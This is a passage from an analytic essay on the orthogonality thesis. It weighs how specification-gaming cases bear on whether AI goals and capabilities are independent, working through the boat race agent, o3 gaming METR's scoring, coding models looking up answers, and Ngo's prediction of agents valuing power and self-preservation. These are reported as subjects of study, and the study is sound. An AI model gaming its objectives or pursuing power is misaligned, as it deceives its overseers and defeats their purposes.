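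A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* objected that the orthogonality thesis says that, for any goal, some possible artificial general intelligence would try to carry it out. It doesn't require that builders can mix and match parts of different systems. That is a fair defence of the possibility version, and the no-extra-cost version survives for a similar reason, since a designer could build a specialised agent for each goal. Millidge's point is a bigger problem for the view that developers would finish a system's intelligence first and choose its goal afterwards.

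Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Dung's reinforcement learning argument in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which rejects separating intelligence from values as unrealistic, because the two evolved together in living things and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Dung can accept much of this, because he allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in human beings. A machine's learning can also depend on its goal without the goal being a good one. For example, an agent that learned only what helped it collect pebbles would have an intelligence shaped by pointless values.

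### From one game to broad ability

Dung's most serious concession is that nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could also train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some could, having that ability would limit what a system's reward could be, and so indirectly what its goals could be. A critic could then meet Dung's challenge by showing that certain goals are needed to learn certain abilities.

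Silver and his colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as ways of maximizing reward. They infer that whether a system becomes intelligent may have little to do with which goal its designers choose, and they too use the word "orthogonal" for this. They argue that this is because agents in a complicated world need similar abilities for very different goals. A kitchen robot would need perception and dexterity whether its reward depended on cleanliness or on how healthily people ate.

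They apply this even to a goal as pointless as Bostrom's example of counting grains of sand. An agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to find its way to beaches and understand how tides move stones in order to collect as many as possible. Later it might persuade people to help, invent machinery, or set up a pebble-collecting corporation. If training on this reward produced all these abilities, that would answer Dung's open question the way he needs.

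The evidence for this is thin. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, agents that learned Atari games and robots that learned to grip objects, but they admit that these tasks are far narrower than anything an animal faces. They call the wider claim a conjecture, offer no guarantee about how quickly a system would learn, and accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. A hostile response, TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls their thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and complains that they repeat it without specific evidence. Silver and Richard Sutton made a similar claim in 2025, writing that achieving a simple goal in a complex environment may often require many skills (quoted in Byrnes, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*).

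A corporation could plausibly help an agent collect pebbles, but it is less plausible that an agent rewarded only for pebbles would learn to found one. Picking up pebbles by hand gives it no evidence that a company would do better, and its first clumsy attempts at business would probably leave it with fewer pebbles. This is the sparse reward problem again, because the agent gets plenty of reward for simple behaviour but almost none for the first steps towards anything more ambitious.

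People sometimes suspect that a machine that cared only about paperclips would be a poor scientist because it would lack curiosity. Yudkowsky replies that it needs only to understand, at least as well as we do, why research would eventually lead to more paperclips. His reply works for an agent already intelligent enough to see the connection. An agent at the start of training can't see it yet, and might need a separate reward for exploring to become that intelligent. If so, not every reward function could produce broad ability. But an agent rewarded for exploration and pebbles could still end up with goals that people find worthless, so a need for curiosity wouldn't show that intelligence brings good goals with it.

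The systems with the broadest abilities today are large language models, and no one trained them by rewarding them for collecting pebbles. Dung cites commercial language models as support for his premise that most leading systems learn by reinforcement, because developers train them on human feedback after they have learned to predict text. In a 2025 comment under *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says that the vast majority of such a model's behavioural tendencies come from pretraining, the earlier stage. Reinforcement learning then raises some of these tendencies above others. A commenter under his later post on reward functions thinks reinforcement learning matters more, since it selects which of a pretrained model's many possible behaviours actually appear.

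On either account, reward alone didn't produce the broad ability. Gui's finding that leading coding models try to look up answers shows that gaming isn't confined to simple agents in video games. It doesn't settle Dung's question, because those models had learned a great deal from human writing before anyone rewarded them for code. That suggests another test of the training version, in which developers train copies of one pretrained model towards very different goals and see whether the copies remain equally capable.

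Dung also doubts that his argument extends to systems trained without reinforcement learning, because it is harder to determine what their final goals would be. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained only by supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce correct answers, can't have goals at all. If he is right, a very capable system of that kind would be neither an example of the independence claim nor a counterexample, since it would have no final goal to compare with its intelligence. Dung was bolder in his 2023 paper, which described ChatGPT's goal as probably a blend of predicting text and maximizing positive human feedback. He also mentions an exception within reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that don't simply maximize a reward function fixed from outside.

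### A gaming system as an existence proof

Yudkowsky stresses that the thesis has the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that", and that it covers every possible design, so a single example can support it. The boat shows that a system can be superhuman at something and still have, in Dung's modest sense of "goal", a goal that nobody thinks worthwhile. This refutes the view that competence always requires a sensible goal.

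Most people who doubt the independence claim can hold that goals converge only in minds intelligent enough to reflect on their ends, and the boat is nowhere near that level. On Bostrom's graph, it is a single point near the bottom of the intelligence axis. A thousand more examples of gaming by similar systems would add points only in that region.

Yudkowsky gives examples for the top of the intelligence range in which the designer can fill in any goal, but like AIXI they are mathematical descriptions that nobody can run. As of early 2017, the most advanced of these could reason about themselves and keep their goals stable, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that meant 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for a statement of size n, a statement of size 10 would take more than 10³⁰⁸ steps.

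The boat isn't very intelligent, and the extremely intelligent formal agents exist only on paper. Someone who expects all highly intelligent machines to become kind has to explain what would prevent people from building one that doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks they would have to claim that researchers can make the formal designs efficient for an agent that protects sentient life but not for one that makes paperclips. No system that games its specification refutes that claim, though it is hard to see what would make it true.

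The boat gives the no-extra-difficulty version a little support, since its designers produced a pointless goal by accident, without special machinery. But the extra difficulty critics have in mind is that of stopping an intelligent mind from noticing that its goal is pointless, and the boat wasn't capable of noticing. Gaming cases don't support the statistical version, because they show that some competent systems behave pointlessly, but not what share do or whether that share changes as systems become more intelligent.

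This leaves the training version, which Dung's argument supports best. The evidence for it is good in narrow systems trained by reinforcement learning on rewards that are neither too sparse nor too easy, and would be nearly as good without the examples of gaming. Dung claims only an "analogue of the orthogonality thesis" for such systems, and treats the extension to superintelligence as a tentative inference.

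How much harm a system with an arbitrary goal would do is a further question. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) at first used the expected result of a maximally competent agent with a reward function unrelated to human preferences. This definition was dropped because it relied on facts about the environment that weren't obvious, in particular what such an agent would be likely to achieve there. Dung says the risk of catastrophe is significant if a superintelligence is likely to exist and if it is very difficult to give it harmless goals, but he calls both assumptions strong. The second is a form of the specification-difficulty claim.

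## The view that gaming shows only a faulty specification

A simpler explanation of gaming is that the designers specified the task badly. Krakovna and colleagues write that misspecification of the task causes these behaviours, "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm". The algorithm is designed to find a policy that scores highly, and in the boat race it found one. If this explanation is complete, the boat race shows only that OpenAI chose a poor score, and we can't infer from it which goals a very capable mind could have.

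### Move 37 and the flipped brick

Krakovna and colleagues give Move 37, from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, as their example of ingenuity under a good specification. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces recollections of that game from people at DeepMind. David Silver says players were so shocked that they thought AlphaGo's operator might have made a mistake. Go players learn to play this kind of move, a shoulder hit, on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Marc Lanctot remembers that he and his colleagues were unsure for an hour or two how the game would unfold. The move turned out to be brilliant, and Go players now consider it reasonable.

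Experts couldn't tell at first whether AlphaGo's Move 37 was an insight or a blunder. It was a success because it helped AlphaGo win, which was what the designers wanted. *MONA* (2025), a paper about preventing reward hacking, attributes the quality of the move to Go's perfectly specified reward. The reward for raising the bottom face of a brick was not perfectly specified. On this account, Move 37 counts as a success and the brick solution as a failure only because of their objectives.

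Some cases fall in between. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that Martin Riedmiller and others trained for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnets. The controller kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists were amazed it worked, and asked the team not to do it again. The controller had found a new strategy, but nobody had specified that it should avoid straining the machine. The team removed those coils from its control and retrained it.

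Some evidence suggests that the task is at fault. In the 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that walked quickly by selecting those whose centre of mass had the greatest horizontal velocity. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over instead of walking. Reinforcement learning later produced similar exploits in a two-dimensional simulator. Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking isn't specific to one optimization method. Evolution and reinforcement learning work very differently, but both favour whatever scores well, so the way the task is scored is probably the cause.

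Successful repairs also support this view. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens that looked new. It stopped in the starting town beside some animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Repairs don't always stop the gaming, however. Agents playing StarCraft II received rewards for damaging enemy units, so they let the enemy's shields regenerate and then damaged them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

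But part of the diagnosis is true by definition, because nothing counts as gaming unless the specification differs from what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues also use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any extra rewards, so the layout of the boat's course is part of the specification. Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably wouldn't have learned to circle forever without the lagoon. Under this broad definition, almost any fault outside the learning algorithm counts as a fault in the specification.

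One could just as reasonably blame the learner. Human players do well enough with the same score because they know what a race is. The score was faulty only for a learner that lacked this knowledge or didn't use it. Krakovna and colleagues themselves ask whether anyone could design agents that correct their designers' false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

The diagnosis also supports part of Dung's position. If an algorithm works equally well on good and bad objectives, what a system becomes good at depends on what its designers reward, whether or not it is worth doing. Dharna and colleagues say that powerful optimization "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". This is close to the training version of the independence claim, at least for the methods and systems they describe. The disagreement is about whether anything similar holds for much more capable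 minds.

### Three gaps in the inference

#### The goals are all near misses

Designers choose a reward because it usually goes along with something they want. Damaging enemies usually helps to win a battle, and seeing new screens usually means that a player is making progress. A system that games such a reward therefore ends up with a goal that, as written, is close to a human one. If someone deliberately trained a machine to count sand and it did so, this would not count as gaming and would not appear in a list of examples. Gaming cases therefore come from a small region of possible goals, while the possibility version covers almost all of them. A critic could accept every case and still think that intelligent machines cannot have some large categories of goals.

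A goal described much like a human one can still produce very different results. A team at OpenAI that included Paul Christiano trained a language model to write text that a second model would rate as positive. According to Dharna and colleagues, the model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. In at least one case it ended its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano explained that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. An obsession with weddings seems about as arbitrary as one with paperclips. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly any imperfect proxy can diverge somewhat from the intended goal.

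This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The wedding model also lost most of its usefulness for writing anything else, so it isn't a clear example of broad ability used for a strange goal.

#### The systems are narrow

The boat agent could play only one game. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward can produce broad abilities, and some people think the results so far are evidence against it. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, a forum post, discusses whether developers could realistically build a general intelligence with a given goal. It says they can't so far, because protein-folding models only fold proteins and chess engines model nothing outside the board. It describes each such failure as usually weak evidence that narrow rewards can't produce general ability.

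The post's chess example is very weak evidence. A chess engine trains only on chess, so learning about anything else would not have helped it win. Its narrowness might come from its environment rather than its reward. A better test would give a system a narrow reward in a rich environment where broad knowledge would help it earn that reward. The post's other example, that language models perform poorly outside language, is out of date. The post also concerns what developers can achieve in practice, so even if it were right, it would challenge the training version without refuting the possibility version.

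#### The early agents didn't know what people wanted

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post from an organisation that tests AI models, points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was gaming anything.

The same was true of agents that played NetHack, where the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed too rarely for success to be the only reward, so researchers usually reward the game's score, which also goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and kept killing monsters. Dharna and colleagues comment that the agents didn't know this was undesirable.

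Krakovna and colleagues compare gaming to a student copying homework, but the student knows what homework is for and copies anyway. The boat agent had no concept of a race, so it did not reject the intended goal in favor of points. People who think that understanding leads minds to good goals would not expect an agent that understood nothing to behave better.

### How much the boat's behaviour is worth as evidence

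Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the evidence favours it.

One hypothesis is that a system's goals depend on its training, however much it understands. This extends the training version of the independence claim to very capable systems. The possibility version doesn't help here, because it assigns no probabilities and could be true even if no real system ever gamed its objective. The rival hypothesis is that goals converge, but only above some level of understanding, and that below that level systems learn to do whatever their training rewards.

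Under both hypotheses, a simple agent with a flawed score will probably exploit the flaw. Suppose the boat's behaviour has a probability of 0.9 under each. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely before watching the boat should still think so afterwards.

Recent language models sometimes game an objective even though they can correctly state what its designers meant, according to METR. If the probability of this behavior is 0.5 under independence and 0.1 under convergence, it is five times as likely under independence. A prior of 50 percent for independence then rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent.

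| Observation (all probabilities invented) | Under independence | Under convergence above a threshold | Even prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles the lagoon | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| A system that can state what was meant games anyway | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| A system that can state what was meant does not game | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |

The second observation is informative only because the opposite result would have supported the opposite conclusion. The numbers also depend on how much understanding convergence is assumed to require. Someone who thinks it requires far more than any present system has would put 0.5 in both columns, which would return the ratio to 1. That position is consistent, but it makes the convergence hypothesis untestable on present systems, so their good behaviour couldn't support the hypothesis either.

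The likelihood ratios from different cases can be multiplied only if the cases are independent of one another, given each hypothesis. Three such cases with a ratio of 5 each would give 125, raising an even prior to more than 99 percent. But if all three involve the same model, the second and third were likely after the first whichever hypothesis is true, so they add little. Sims's falling creatures and their later relatives are too similar to count as several separate pieces of evidence about intelligence and goals. They do help with the narrower question of what causes gaming, because different methods produced them.

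### What the catalogues leave out

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of gaming by 2020, from existing lists and submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes and invite more. They leave out most of the staged tests in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour, which removes one source of bias. But they selected the anecdotes for being surprising, so cases where an agent behaved as expected are unlikely to appear. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes the known cases as "largely catalogued observationally", meaning that someone noticed them after training or deployment.

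A catalogue like this can contain many true stories without helping us tell which hypothesis is right. Suppose researchers test 50 systems that can state what was meant, and each games its objective with the invented probabilities above. The chance that at least one does so is almost exactly 1 under independence and 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent, under convergence. So a report that some such system gamed its objective is almost no evidence for either hypothesis. We need to know how many of the 50 did, since we would expect about 25 under independence and about 5 under convergence.

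Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar complaint about research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but researchers hadn't worked out how often such apt combinations would turn up by chance. Enthusiasm faded after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think anecdotes are useful illustrations, but want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

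METR found that OpenAI's model o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on one set of tasks, but that gaming was more than 43 times as common on another set. On one task in the second set, the model eventually gamed every run. METR suggests that gaming may have been more common in the second set because the model could see the whole scoring function on those tasks. Someone who had seen only the second set of results would have a very different idea of the model from someone who had seen only the first.

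Checking only high-scoring runs can also miss cases of gaming. METR first inspected runs with unusually high scores. When its staff read every run on the affected tasks, they found far more cases, because many attempts to game the scoring had failed.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often models gamed eight settings that allowed it. In one, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers counted as gaming only how much more often the model left out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones. The ape researchers lacked this kind of baseline, which prevents a model that often forgets the link from being mistaken for one that is gaming.

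Even a good count of specification gaming needs interpretation, because a system can fail to game an objective through incompetence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that some less capable models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to reach the point where they could cheat, so those runs are not evidence of good goals.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, suspect the same bias in the 19 studies they reviewed, since null results attract less attention. They still rated the evidence on reward hacking only "weakly plausible", which is a judgment of its quality and not an estimate of probability. The rating rested on two studies, in which gaming was uncommon and occurred in artificial conditions.

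### Whether anyone holds the view that gaming refutes

Someone who sees gaming as evidence for independence can reply that it refutes the view that a system good enough at optimizing will have acquired the intended goal. The boat was better than people at collecting points but had no tendency to race. Krakovna and colleagues agree with Dung that more skill at optimizing can take a system further from what its designers wanted.

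Defenders of the refuted view are hard to find. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an "unspoken assumption" that better performance would bring greater alignment and safety. If it is unspoken, the people who hold it have presumably not argued for it.

The philosophers whom Dung criticises are writing about highly intelligent systems, so their arguments don't apply to a program that can only steer a boat. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so a system with high general intelligence would be likely to have both abilities. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible, since people can.

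They are also about good goals, which aren't the same as intended ones. Going round in circles in a video game is morally no worse than winning the race. A machine that came to care about morality might also disappoint its designers, if they had wanted something bad or silly. Most of the famous gaming cases have no moral stakes, so they couldn't show whether a more intelligent system would care about morality.

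Developers are more likely to hold the refuted view out of habit than as a theory. A developer whose system behaves oddly may hope that more training will fix it, without asking why it should. The boat is good evidence against that hope, since more training on the same score would probably have made it better at circling the lagoon.

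## The view that goals and capability develop together

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, grants that minds with almost any combination of intelligence and goals are possible, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the machines people will build. He points out that almost all the ways of putting together the parts of a car would leave it without a steering wheel, yet we still expect cars to have one. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he questions whether engineers can make a system capable separately from giving it goals. He thinks capability and goals usually develop together, and gives specification gaming as one reason.

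Garfinkel says that people who used Bostrom's thesis to predict what real machines would do relied on an extra assumption. They talked of "loading" a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, into a machine that was already intelligent. He calls this assumption, which is the training version of the independence claim, the process orthogonality thesis.

### Thermostats, Deep Blue and the dust robot

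Like Dung, Garfinkel says that a system has a goal if it is useful to think of the system as trying to achieve that goal. Programmers, learning algorithms and evolution produce agents through a long series of changes, such as new lines of code, updates to a policy or genetic mutations. If the training version were true, we could sort most of these changes into those that affect what the agent can do and those that affect what it is trying to do. Garfinkel thinks the changes very often affect both.

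His simplest example is an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. Because of the strip, we can usefully describe the thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, and the strip is also how it does so. Without the strip, the thermostat would lose its ability to control the heating as well as its goal.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a less clear case. Its designers built in a lot of chess knowledge that would be little use for anything else. But Garfinkel concedes that a minus sign in the right place might turn it into a program that tries to lose. He expects it would be worse at losing than it was at winning, though perhaps still fairly good. Some engineering, such as faster hardware, also helps with nearly every goal. So he thinks goals and capability can be separated to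 some degree, but not cleanly.

On this view, progress in making useful machines depends on progress in giving them goals. Suppose developers reward a house-cleaning robot for removing dust, and it games this reward by tearing up cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would let this robot into their home, and better learning algorithms alone would only help it tear up cushions faster. To make a robot that people would use, the developers need a better way to convey what they want, perhaps by training it on people's judgements of its work.

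Dung could use the same robot as evidence for the training version. The robot is good at finding dust, which is a skill in Bostrom's sense, but it lacks the intended goal. Garfinkel reaches the opposite conclusion because he uses "capability" to mean something closer to usefulness, and a robot that wrecks the sofa isn't useful. His argument gives developers a strong reason not to separate skill from good goals in anything they hope to sell, but it doesn't show that the two are hard to separate in a laboratory.

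The strength of the reason depends on customers' tolerance for specification gaming. Customers wouldn't accept a ruined sofa, but they do accept coding models that sometimes look up answers, because the models are helpful most of the time.

Garfinkel himself worries about tasks whose results, unlike a torn cushion, are hard to judge. Suppose a system advises a government on pensions, and its developers reward it for advice that officials rate highly. If it learned to give advice that merely sounded good, the harm might take thirty years to appear, and officials would probably keep using the system in the meantime. In work like this, a system could become much more skilled and more widely used without anyone having given it the right goal.

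### Which ways of building a machine keep the two apart

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought it was a little unclear what "orthogonal" could mean for processes, so he offered a more exact statement. Take any process for developing an intelligent system with goals. Ngo's version of the thesis is true of that process if:

1. it includes a subprocess that builds in intelligence and another that builds in goals, which may run at the same time; and
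2. developers could vary greatly how much intelligence or which goals they build in, without much affecting how well the other subprocess works.

On this definition, the training version can be true of one method and false of another. Ngo considers several.

| Method | Does independence hold? |
|---|---|
| A search program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the outcomes | Yes. Reversing the scores would make it very good at losing. |
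| Deep Blue | No. Its designers would also have to change its built-in rules of thumb about chess. |
| Training a system from scratch on one objective | Doubtful. Only some objectives lead to intelligence, and limited data may rule out some goals. |
| Pretraining on a large body of text, then training towards a goal | Perhaps mostly, if pretraining supplies most of the capability and later training most of the goals. |
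| A planner that uses a separately trained model to evaluate its plans | Perhaps, but the two would probably work better if developers trained them together. |

The planner is a doubtful case because the model that evaluates plans has to interpret how the planner represents outcomes, which is easier if the two have learned together. The combination of pretraining and later training matters most in practice because developers make language models this way. Ngo called it an open empirical question how much each stage affects the other's role, and researchers have since begun to measure this.

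Ngo doesn't think people should be reassured if the training version turns out to be false, because we would still need to know which goals tend to come with capability. He predicts that agents trained on hard enough objectives in rich enough environments will come to want self-preservation, resources, knowledge and power for their own sake. If agents that value power score better, training will favour them, even if they never work out that power is useful. The exact goals would depend on the training environment, so an agent that had no way to improve itself in training wouldn't acquire self-improvement as a final goal.

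The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed with Ngo that a strong form of the thesis is wrong, because an agent has to learn a goal that leads to good behaviour in training. But he thought capabilities could still progress faster than alignment, the match between a system's goals and what people want. He pictured two axes, one for how well a system's skills hold up in unfamiliar situations and one for how well its goal does. A system can score high on the first and low on the second.

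Suppose, for example, that the dust robot's developers replace the dust reward with people's ratings, and test the robot in a hundred homes where the cushions happen to be clean inside. A robot whose goal was to please the residents would behave just like one whose goal was to get rid of dust, and the developers would sell either. In a home with dusty cushions, the robot with the dust goal would tear them open, using all the skill it had learned in the test homes. Garfinkel's customers would have had no reason to reject it beforehand.

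Hubinger added that if this couldn't happen, much of the case for expecting trained systems to end up with the wrong goals would fail too, so he thought some version of the thesis was important. Ngo accepted that the thesis might be a useful simplification, like a physicist's assumption that a cow is a sphere, but thought it broke down when applied to the series of tasks an agent would need to learn from to become generally intelligent.

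Researchers agree less about how far real systems go wrong in this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that goals can change somewhat when systems enter new environments, but finds no existing case that comes close to what a catastrophe would require. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, such as an agent that collects keys and ignores the chests. This is a fair objection to predictions of disaster, but Hubinger's reply requires only that a system can keep its skill in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, which simple examples are enough to show.

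### When rewarding the wrong thing works better

Jessica Taylor, who has written several criticisms of the orthogonality thesis, uses the video game Minecraft to argue that some goals are better than others for producing capable agents. Rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice. The agent is much more likely to win if its developers reward it for exploring and finding new resources, even though they don't want those things for their own sake.

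For example, suppose winning a game takes ten discoveries in a row, and random play has a one-in-ten chance of making each. Random play would win about once in ten billion games. An agent that is rewarded for each discovery and learns to repeat it would need about ten attempts per discovery, or a hundred in total.

Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal architecture, because some reward functions produce agents that are better at getting the things that help with almost any goal. She suspects the same of nearly every architecture. Evolution may be another example, since it gave people desires that tended to result in passing on their genes, rather than a single overriding desire to do so.

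This is a more serious problem for the training version than some rewards arriving too rarely, because it suggests which goals training will favour instead. It also helps explain why designers keep using rewards that agents can game. A reward for exploring is a proxy, and the Pokémon agent that stopped beside the animated water was still being rewarded for exploring.

Taylor allows that some architecture may suit every goal, and regards this as the best form of the orthogonality thesis. Taylor's example therefore doesn't undermine the possibility version. It also doesn't suggest that capable agents will have goals people approve of. Exploring and gathering resources would help an agent meant to beat Minecraft, but would help just as much if its designers wanted it to cover the whole map in dirt.

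### Whether an agent needs to be curious

A defender of the independence claim can also repeat Yudkowsky's point that an agent can explore without valuing exploration for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that an agent could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and compare that with the time and resources needed to get it.

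Suppose a paperclip maximizer notices an odd patch of ground. In the time it would take to dig there, it could make 10 paperclips. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance of finding enough metal for 5,000, digging is worth 50 paperclips on average, so it should dig.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could do without curiosity even where it seems most valuable, when nobody could have estimated the benefit of information in advance. The agent could study past cases in which information proved useful for unforeseen reasons, and learn what kinds of oddity are usually worth investigating. It might always look into a strange squawking noise, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging was easy. They think a superintelligence that started out curious might even replace its curiosity with this kind of calculation, which wouldn't distract it with useless puzzles. But they concede that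 language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

The agent also has to be patient. Suppose research would yield 1,000 paperclips after 100 steps, while ordinary work would yield one now. If the agent multiplies the value of a paperclip by 0.99 for each step of delay, the research is worth about 366 paperclips now. If it multiplies by 0.9, the research is worth less than a thirtieth of a paperclip, so the agent will never do it, however well it understands the benefits. So some goals do make an agent less inclined to learn. But this depends on how much the agent cares about the future, and a patient agent could want paperclips as easily as anything else.

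An agent might still need a reward for exploring before it was intelligent enough to make such calculations. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether agents would learn to explore if training rewarded only performance on the task. They used small grid worlds and multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payouts. The agents explored only when the environment had recurring structure and they could remember what had happened before. Surprisingly, some still explored when the researchers removed their ability to learn from long-delayed rewards.

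This is good evidence that an agent can learn to be curious for the sake of something else. But levers and small grids are much easier than Minecraft. Training can't teach an agent that exploring is useful unless exploring sometimes leads to a reward, and an agent rewarded only for beating Minecraft will almost never receive one. The defenders have a good answer to the claim that an intelligent agent must value knowledge for its own sake, but a weaker one to Taylor's claim about how to train an intelligent agent.

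### What general ability requires

Beren Millidge's argument is also about practice. He argues that keeping goals and intelligence separate, so that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running, takes a lot of resources. He thinks the trade-off between this flexibility and the resources it requires will help determine whether the future contains one very general system, several, or many specialised ones.

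Language models seem to switch goals more easily than this argument might lead one to expect. A user can ask the same model for a sonnet and then for help with a tax return. Developers have already done most of the necessary training in pretraining, and millions of users can share the result. One reader of Millidge's argument suggested that these models can adapt to any goal a person might plausibly have, because those goals appear in their training text. That would be a much smaller range than the independence claim requires, though still a large one.

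Another reader noticed that the argument could be comforting or alarming, depending on the training. If goals that suit the training are easier to instil, a system trained to chat should be easy to make friendly and hard to make power-hungry. The reverse would be true of a system trained to win long strategic games.

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* goes further and suggests that a system with a narrow objective has too little to learn from and so would never become generally intelligent, except perhaps with an enormous amount of computing power. Its examples of narrow systems are weak evidence for this, but the idea is plausible because training teaches a system only what helps it score better.

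Language prediction complicates this view. According to the post, it has generalized further than most other training objectives, yet predicting the next word is a very narrow objective. The breadth comes from the text, because predicting the next word of a chemistry paper takes different knowledge from predicting the next word of a love letter. Someone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent can therefore argue that general ability requires rich data or a rich environment, and that developers could combine either with a pointless goal.

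But a system may pick up goals from its training data. If the only practical way to build a generally intelligent system is to start from human writing, every such system will begin with whatever values it has picked up there, even if developers later try to train them away. This would restrict the training version without affecting the possibility version, which covers systems that nobody has a practical way to build.

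### Values as a guide to what matters

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they learn knowledge and values together from the same text. He also thinks an intelligent system needs values to function. No agent can examine every possibility in the real world, so it needs a way to ignore nearly all of them. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the frame problem. Values solve it for living things by directing their attention to what matters to them, such as food and danger, and away from most of the background.

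Heylighen uses chess to show how many possibilities a problem can contain. With about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible games, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. A language model chooses likely continuations rather than comparing all of these, and in human writing the likely continuations are usually consistent with ordinary values as well as facts. If someone asked a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, Heylighen expects it would suggest machinery and materials, and says there is zero probability that it would suggest using human flesh.

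Zero is too strong, but he is probably right about what such a model would normally do. He also predicts that if a developer forced a language model to maximize a single measure and disregard everything else, the model would be more likely to exploit loopholes. It would also become less intelligent, because it would lose its sense of what was relevant. On this account, reward hacking is one of the bad effects of trying to separate a system's goal from the rest of what it has learned.

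AlphaZero is a counterexample to the more general part of this argument. It learned to play chess without examining 10⁸⁸ games or absorbing any human values. It learned which positions deserved attention from wins and losses alone. An intelligent agent does need a sense of what is relevant, but it can develop one that fits its own goal, as an agent that collected pebbles would.

Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with exact rules, and that nobody has built a system that learned to cope with the open world in the same way. That is a reasonable doubt about the training version, but it doesn't show that the values that make an agent competent must be ones people share. Learning from human text doesn't prevent gaming either, since the coding models that look up answers also learned from it.

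### Whether a pointless goal would survive

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, argues that a system might acquire a pointless goal in training and later lose it. Lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but denies that a system with a goal as thin as making paperclips would keep that goal after a long period of learning, altering itself and competing with others.

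One reason is that keeping the goal would burden the system. Each time its understanding of physics changed, it would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip. It would have to refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and it would face rivals that pursued power and intelligence directly. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources are more than means to other goals. On this view, the systems that won this competition would come to value intelligence itself and might have no interest in human beings.

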